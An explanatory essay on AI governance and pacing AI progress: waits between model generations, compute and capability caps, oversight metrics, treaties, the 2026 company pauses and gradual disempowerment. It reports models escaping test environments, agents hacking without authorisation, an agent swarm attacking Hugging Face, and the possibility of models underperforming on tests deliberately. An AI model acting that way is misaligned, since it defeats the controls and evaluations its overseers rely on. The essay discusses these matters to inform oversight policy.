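This is the clearest exception to the smooth growth of rich economies, and it was caused by politics and war, not by a change in the rate of invention. World output falls less easily because few wars damage every large economy at once.

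### The date of a law and the change in behaviour

Laws, unlike most revolutions, usually take effect on a published timetable. The European Union's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. In 2026 the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and added new bans. The table combines the Act's original dates with the changes reported by The National Law Review in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

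| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses, such as social scoring |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The European Commission's power to enforce those duties |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models released before August 2025 |
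| 2 December 2027 | First group of high-risk duties, originally due in August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | Second group of high-risk duties, originally due in August 2027 |

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover. This was a formal jump, with no matching jump in behaviour. Several large developers had already signed a voluntary code of practice in 2025, though Meta refused. Many EU countries missed the August 2025 deadline for naming the authorities that would supervise the Act. The technical standards companies needed for high-risk systems were also late, which was a main reason for the postponement.

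A postponement is a formal change that takes a day to come into force and may leave daily practice as it was. Parents, schools and employers can also change what they consider acceptable over a few years without any new law. Assessments of how quickly institutions respond to AI should therefore track inspections, fines and tests of models as well as the dates set in law.

The whole process was also slow compared with the technology. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, and legislators wrote most of the rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Enforcement began five years and three months after the proposal. At the older pace of one doubling every 196 days, METR's time horizon for AI models would grow about 900-fold in that time.

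### Whether fast technology brings more institutional jumps

If institutions behave like earthquake faults, faster technology should make their corrections larger as well as more frequent. Suppose a law falls behind technology by one unit a year, legislators start work when the gap reaches ten units, and a new law takes three years to pass. They then make a 13-unit correction every 13 years. If technology moves five times as fast, the gap reaches ten units after two years and 25 by the time the new law passes, so they make a 25-unit correction every five years. The corrections are larger because the gap widens more during the three years it takes to pass the law. A regulator that could update the rules every year would make smaller corrections.

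Faster change could also mean that laws go longer without being updated. Legislators have limited time, so if ten new technologies arrive at once, most may get no attention until something goes wrong. In the meantime, the effects of the old rules would shift as circumstances changed.

Direct evidence is scarce. *Explaining Punctuations*, a study of American federal spending from 1947 to 2009, found that bursts of change were about as common late in the period as early on, even though computers and the internet had arrived. The exception was a spike in 2009, when the government tried to revive the economy after the financial crisis. However, budgets may not show the full effect of a new technology, because much of the government's response is regulation that costs it little. The speed of invention also didn't change enough during the period to provide a strong test.

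The effect of faster communication is easier to predict for social norms. The groups in the naming experiment tipped after a certain number of encounters, regardless of how many days those took. If people have ten times as many encounters a day, the same shift in opinion takes a tenth of the time, even if it requires a minority of the same size. Faster communication also makes it easier to plant such a minority. Centola and colleagues mention reports that the Chinese government pays people to pose as ordinary users on social media and steer conversations. AI could make such accounts much cheaper, although people who suspect them may become harder to persuade.

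The record for AI covers only a few years. In 2026, several companies paused some of their work within weeks of serious incidents, and six signed a voluntary accord with the White House. Neither step required legislation. European Union legislators amended the AI Act that year, and their largest change gave companies more time to comply.

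## What avoiding a singularity would require

To prevent a singularity, companies or governments would have to slow part of the feedback loop that drives AI progress. Progress accelerates only if each round of improvement speeds up research more than the rising difficulty of research slows it down, and it becomes singular only if the time each round takes also shrinks towards zero. Companies or governments could therefore lengthen the time between model generations, limit compute, require people to do some of the research, or cap how much capability may rise in a given period. In 2026 a few AI companies stopped risky work within weeks, while most governments were still deciding what to regulate.

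Physical delays probably rule out infinite growth anyway, so the practical aim is to give people time to test and respond to each system. Ord adds two blunter restrictions: enforced pauses when AI reaches set levels of capability, and bans on certain kinds of self-improvement.

### A minimum time between generations

Any fixed minimum on the time between generations rules out singular growth, but a short one still allows enormous growth. If each generation multiplies capability by *g*, and at least *T* months separate one generation from the next, then over a year

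growth ≤ g^(12/T)

With a minimum of six months between generations, at most two generations fit into a year. If each generation doubles capability, capability can grow at most fourfold in a year, but if each brings a tenfold gain, it can grow a hundredfold. With a one-month minimum, even doubling would allow 4,096-fold growth in a year. A minimum interval therefore does little to limit growth unless something also limits the gain from each generation. It also gives developers a reason to put more into each model, which makes the steps larger.

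Anthropic adopted a milder rule on 30 November 2026. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research into more capable models, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, recommended waiting 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

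A waiting period adds to the time it takes to build a model, so it matters more as building gets faster. The table shows how much capability would grow in a year if each generation doubled it and work on the next model started only after the wait.

| Time to build a model | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 17 times | 11 times | 5 times | 4 times |
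| 30 days | 4,600 times | 310 times | 17 times | 8 times |
| 7 days | 5,000 trillion times | 170,000 times | 44 times | 14 times |

A 14-day wait changes little as long as a new model takes about three months to build. If AI cut that time to a week, growth would still be explosive with a 14-day wait, but a 90-day wait would keep it below today's 17-fold figure in the first row.

The wait costs a company fairly little, because it can sell the new model and use it for safety research in the meantime. Developers can also get around it easily, either by using the previous model to keep working on the next one or by improving a finished model with further training or changes to its harness. A stricter rule would have to start a new waiting period after any large gain in capability, whether or not the developer had trained a new model.

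### Limits on compute, human work and capability gains

Limiting compute slows every round of research, but it might only delay a software-driven intelligence explosion. It would work best if researchers can't replace large experiments with better ideas. A limit on all chips leaves less compute for everyone who uses AI, while a limit only on training runs lets chips accumulate, which would allow a sudden jump in the size of training runs if the limit ended.

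A fixed limit on training compute also becomes looser every year. If algorithmic efficiency triples annually, after five years a run just within the limit can achieve what would have taken 243 times as much compute at the start. To keep capability constant, regulators would have to cut the limit by two thirds every year. Eventually the limit would apply to computers that universities and ordinary businesses own.

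Requiring human work in every round of research limits how much AI can speed up the process. If people must still do a tenth of the research at their old speed, the whole process can become at most ten times as fast, however quickly AI does the rest. A company under this requirement gives up some speed and has to keep paying researchers whose work it could automate.

This rule fails when people approve work they don't understand. Suppose the amount of AI-written code doubles every six months while the number of reviewers stays the same. After two years, each line gets a sixteenth of the attention it used to. Reviewers who no longer write code may also lose the detailed knowledge they need to find mistakes. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* points out that Anthropic's published figures on automation don't show whether its staff understand the work.

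A cap on capability gains limits the speed of progress directly. Suppose regulators allowed 1.5 points a month on the Epoch Capabilities Index, slightly more than the recent pace of 14 to 16 points a year. Since models arrive in steps, the cap would have to set a minimum wait between them. After deploying one model, a developer would have to wait six months to deploy a successor that scores 9 points higher, but only two months for one that scores 3 points higher. Longer waits for larger steps would remove the incentive to pack more into each generation.

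Such a cap depends on how well the score measures capability. A dangerous new skill may hardly affect an average over many tests, and a capable model might deliberately do badly on them. The developer also learns the size of the gain only after paying for the training, so an expensive model may sit unused for months. Investors would dislike that and would put pressure on the company to find a test that showed a smaller gain.

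### What inspectors would have to measure

Outsiders can't enforce any of these rules without knowing what happens inside the companies. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose metrics for this in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*. They are most interested in the *oversight gap*, the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Automation can widen the gap by producing more work to check, or narrow it by giving people more time and better tools for checking.

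Companies could begin with simple records of how many researchers they employ, how those researchers spend their time, what AI systems may do without permission, and how often AI takes part in high-stakes decisions. Finding out why reviewers missed past errors takes more effort. Chan and colleagues also want companies to track whether AI speeds up safety research as much as capabilities research. They suggest that governments collect the most sensitive figures confidentially and perhaps publish only industry-wide totals.

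They recommend reading the metrics together. An increase in high-stakes decisions made by AI might be harmless if defects in its work fell, but it would be a serious warning if defects rose too.

Data on how companies spend their research budgets would help show how close the feedback is to sustaining itself. By the budget method described earlier, a company at the threshold would spend at least half its research budget on running AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how they divide research spending between people, data, experiments and AI researchers, along with the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency and the share of technical advances that come from AI.

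Generation times are much easier to record. An inspector needs the dates when staff first used a model, and later its successor, for research. Public release dates are a poor substitute, because companies use models internally before selling them.

International limits would also require governments to know where the chips are. A chip can help prove its location by answering a coded message from a server in a known place. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond through optical fibre, so a chip that answers over fibre within 10 milliseconds is at most about 1,000 kilometres from the server. This could reveal that a chip has left the country it was sold to. It would not show what the chip is computing, so inspectors would also need access to data centres or reliable records of their use.

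Measuring automation, even well, does not limit it. *Comprehension Audits* reports that, as of October 2026, the companies that published figures on automation had not said what level would make them stop. The paper also describes a more active test called *oversight red-teaming*, in which a company tells an AI system to sabotage the company's experiments and then sees whether the usual safeguards catch it. This tests human control directly, though an AI told to cheat may behave differently from one that cheats on its own initiative.

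### From company policies to a treaty

Tom Davidson proposed a policy with specific thresholds in Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025). He considers AI very dangerous once it makes a company's software progress three times as fast as in 2020–23. A company that used to halve its training requirements every year would then halve them every four months, reducing them to an eighth in a year.

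Under Davidson's policy, a company would stop well before that unless it already had strong protections. One warning sign is three years' worth of software progress in 18 months, if AI is plausibly the cause. Companies would measure progress every two months to detect it. Because a sudden acceleration could go from two to three times the old pace before anyone noticed, Davidson adds a second warning sign based on tests, such as an AI system being able to do five of ten chosen research tasks by itself.

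To continue after seeing either sign, a company would need security that could stop a foreign state from stealing its models, and monitoring that could prevent a misaligned AI from corrupting its successors. An outside organisation would also have to approve high-stakes decisions, including any to improve capabilities rapidly. Davidson gives lower priority to a speed limit and to a rule that a company use at least twice as much compute running AI on alignment as on capabilities, a ratio he calls somewhat arbitrary.

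Anthropic may already be close to Davidson's first warning sign. The Straits Times reports that in November 2026 METR found the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. Davidson's measure may differ from METR's, since he compares current software progress with its pace in 2020–23. Anthropic lets METR assess its safety practices, but an assessor that can only report its findings has much less power than one whose approval the company needs.

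Amodei wants legislation to provide some of that power. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out five principles for an American law. Companies would have to assess risks before training a model, using it internally or selling it. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test models and could block unsafe ones. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's. The law would impose the wait of 60 to 90 days. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, regulators could also stop the training or use of models above certain capability thresholds if their safeguards were inadequate.

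A wait of 60 to 90 days after each generation could provide the extra time Amodei hopes to gain. In an earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Suppose those models are two years away, and each generation takes 90 days to build and depends on the one before. A 60-day wait would then delay the critical models by about 16 months, and a 90-day wait by two years. Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay them by less than four months. All three delays would be shorter if developers kept improving the next model during the wait.

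OpenAI put more emphasis on limiting the level of capability. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day as Amodei's second essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for shared safety standards and limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. These limits would change over time. Unlike a speed limit, a limit on capability can stop a dangerous system that arrived slowly. But applying it requires comparing AI with people across many abilities, and if companies can keep raising the limit, it may become a speed limit.

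In 2025, Aaron Scher and colleagues on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's governance team published a draft treaty that goes much further, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10^24 operations, roughly a twentieth of what GPT-4 is thought to have used. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need monitoring. The treaty would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer, because better algorithms would otherwise undermine the compute limit.

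Countries would have to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into monitored facilities. At about 40 per cent of their peak speed, 16 H100s would need five years to perform 10^24 operations, so one hidden group below that size couldn't do much, though many working together could do more. Scher and colleagues think the agreement would be technically sufficient with today's methods, but that future advances could weaken it. They acknowledge that governments don't yet have the political will to adopt it.

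Some American lawmakers want a ban without waiting for a treaty. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, thinks a full pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

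Davidson's policy would be the quickest to adopt, since one company can do it alone, but it lets a company exceed its speed limit to avoid falling behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor. If every company judges its rivals less cautious, none of them has to keep to its limit. A treaty would close that loophole between countries, but it would need an inspection system that no one has yet built.

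### What the companies stopped in 2026

The idea that a company should promise in advance to stop predates the current pauses. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) recommended that each developer state what level of capability it could handle safely and when it would have to stop. METR expected such voluntary promises to be insufficient. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor, the company would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

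In July, employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, about the risks of automating AI research. The same month, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. The attack made a theoretical worry practical, and the first pauses followed within weeks.

| Announced in 2026 | Company | What stopped | For how long | What continued or resumed |
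|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks | OpenAI started its largest planned run on 28 August, after a separate hold |
| 31 August | Anthropic | Outside hacking tests and riskier reinforcement learning | Several weeks | Other training |
| By 25 September | OpenAI | All remaining training, testing and running of its most capable models with tools | Until OpenAI was confident in additional safeguards | Work on less capable models |
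| 30 November | Anthropic | Pre-training of its next model | At least six weeks, until January | Smaller research runs |

The companies made all four decisions themselves, and the first three followed incidents. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) links the August pause to an unreleased model that had escaped its test environment. *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) links Anthropic's pause to agents that had acted on the internet without authorisation. OpenAI stopped again in September after an internal model got around its safeguards to reach the internet. It then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

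Amodei says no incident prompted the November delay. Anthropic used the time to move staff from capabilities to safety and security, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had already moved and more than 100 others were moving. Anthropic also began training sensitive models on isolated computers. The delay changed what people worked on, which is better evidence of restraint than an announcement alone.

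The delays were short compared with the pace of the field. At its recent rate, the leading score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by less than 2 points in six weeks. If time horizons double every four months, they grow by about 30 per cent in that time. A partial pause can have even less effect, because a company can use the idle chips for other work, as OpenAI did in August.

Companies quickly copied one another's easier commitments. In September Amodei promised to give independent evaluators employee-like access, and Altman said that day that OpenAI would do the same. This supports Amodei's theory of a "race to the top", in which responsible practices attract staff and customers, and competitors feel they have to follow. But the blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has provided the full access it promised, because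 outsiders with that much access would see its trade secrets.

Governments encouraged these steps without requiring them. On 29 September six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a voluntary and legally unenforceable White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. A few days earlier, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold further talks. The channel could stop an accident from becoming a crisis, but it doesn't limit how fast either country trains its models.

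The 2026 record shows that companies can halt particular work within days when they see a specific danger, but it provides much less evidence that one company will hold back for long while its competitors continue. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting the industry police itself at all. He notes that Amodei's warning in September came from the company that was winning the race and preparing to sell shares publicly. Amodei himself says that voluntary measures aren't enough and that only a law can secure wide compliance.

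Laws can also fail if companies follow them only in form. thezvi points to the safety framework that Anthropic wrote to satisfy a California law, alongside the policy it actually uses. He worries that a company could write a risk report that met every requirement but revealed little. Regulators would need the power to reject a report and delay the model.

### Rivals who continue

The most common objection to slowing down is that less careful rivals will take the lead. A leader that follows the six-month rule and builds two generations a year will lose a two-generation lead in one year to a rival that builds four. Unlike the couples whose choices slowed population growth, an AI company usually has its own reasons to speed up.

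A leader that is a year ahead can still spend six months on safety and remain in front, unless the rival steals its models or learns from its products. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei therefore combines his call to slow down with limits on China's access to advanced chips, stronger protection against theft, and measures against copying models by training on their answers. thezvi thinks the American lead is large enough to allow considerably more caution.

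A law would remove much of the problem among American companies, because all of them would have to wait. It could also remove a legal risk, since competitors who agree among themselves to slow down may break competition law. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination would need government support. Between countries, the size of the lead and the quality of verification matter much more. A government that can't tell whether its rival has stopped will be reluctant to stop for long.

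### The cost of delayed benefits

Delay also postpones any good AI would do. Amodei mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) develops this objection from the point of view of people alive today. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone now alive will eventually die without superintelligence.

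In a simple example from Bostrom, people have about 40 years left without superintelligence and about 1,400 years with it, provided that nothing goes wrong. Building it raises their life expectancy if the chance of survival is above 40 in 1,400, so they should accept any risk of immediate death below about 97 per cent. His fuller models include safety progress, the quality of life and a preference for benefits that come sooner. In these models, it is often worth accepting a high risk, but not always worth building superintelligence as quickly as possible.

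By a rough calculation, delaying superintelligence by a year would save lives on balance among people alive today if it lowered the chance of everyone dying by more than about 0.75 percentage points. This assumes that superintelligence, if it went well, would immediately prevent all deaths, which now number about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75 per cent of the world's population. If it would prevent only a tenth of deaths in its first year, the delay would need to lower the chance of everyone dying by only about 0.075 points.

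Much of the disagreement is therefore about how quickly safety improves during a delay. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because the models were too weak to show the behaviour that now worries researchers. He, Altman and other industry leaders did not sign an open letter that year asking for a six-month pause, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. Current models have many more faults to study. Under many of his assumptions, Bostrom likewise recommends moving quickly towards advanced AI and then pausing briefly before full use, a strategy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

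Bostrom's result depends on setting aside future generations. If their lives count, a catastrophe that ended humanity would do far more harm than a delay of several years. His argument is strongest against long pauses that produce little safety research, and weaker against a wait of two or three months per generation of AI, especially if people can use existing AI in medicine and science during that time.

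Some critics doubt that a slowdown is necessary, because the danger from automated research may be exaggerated. Noahpinion's *should we pace ai self improvement* recommends preparing now with policies that would do little harm if the danger turned out to be small. Recording generation times and reporting research spending would fit that description, but a ban on large training runs would not.

### Who controls the brakes

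Slowing down can concentrate power. A government that licenses large training runs decides who may build advanced AI, and companies that already have a licence may welcome rules that keep out new competitors. The draft treaty would have inspectors monitor nearly all powerful chips. Such a system could protect people from a reckless developer, but a government could also use it to help favoured companies or watch its opponents.

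Automated research concentrates power in a different way. It could give one company an AI workforce that outperformed millions of human experts, which a few executives could direct without the consent of a large staff. Researchers who object to a project can now resign or warn the public, but copies of an AI system may carry it out. Chan and colleagues list this loss of checks among the possible effects of automation.

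A slowdown needs limits on the people who enforce it. The rules could require several organisations to agree before a company went ahead, and courts could review a regulator's refusal. Publishing the rules and the reasons for each decision would help outsiders detect favouritism. These safeguards take time, and each new veto makes the rules harder to update. A regulator that meets once a year would struggle to supervise a company that produces a new model every month.

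### Losing control gradually

Even a perfect limit on the speed of change might leave people with little control. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that human influence could disappear through many small steps. Studying intermediate systems, which Kulveit had earlier seen as the benefit of continuous progress, would not remove this danger, because people could lose influence even if each system did what its owner wanted.

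The argument starts from the fact that economies, states and cultures have always needed people. Firms need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas spread only if people adopt them. This dependence gives ordinary people influence even where their formal rights are weak. If AI does the work and produces most of what people read, and its owners pay most of the taxes, institutions will have less reason to serve human interests.

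Competition could push organisations to rely less on people. A firm that keeps people in charge may lose to one that lets AI decide faster, and a government that protects such firms may fall behind its rivals. These effects can also reinforce one another, because companies that no longer need workers could use their wealth to influence laws, which could then make it easier to replace more people. All of this could happen without an AI system planning a takeover or anyone making a single disastrous decision.

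States that live on oil revenue are a partial precedent. Their rulers depend less on taxing citizens, and political scientists have often linked this to weaker democracy. Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil and kept them afterwards, so this outcome isn't inevitable. People would also still own property and vote, and they could use AI to understand and defend their interests. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that property and votes depend on institutions that may gradually stop responding to people.

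Kulveit and colleagues rely on reasoning and historical comparison, since no society has yet replaced most human work. They nevertheless identify a weakness in the measures that companies have tried. The first three pauses of 2026 followed incidents that everyone could recognise, but a steady fall in human influence might never produce such an incident. Slower progress would give institutions more time to adapt, though they would still have to be willing to do so. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking human influence directly, requiring human oversight of important decisions, and strengthening democratic institutions. Useful early indicators would include the share of income that goes to workers and the share of government decisions in which officials do more than approve an AI's recommendation.
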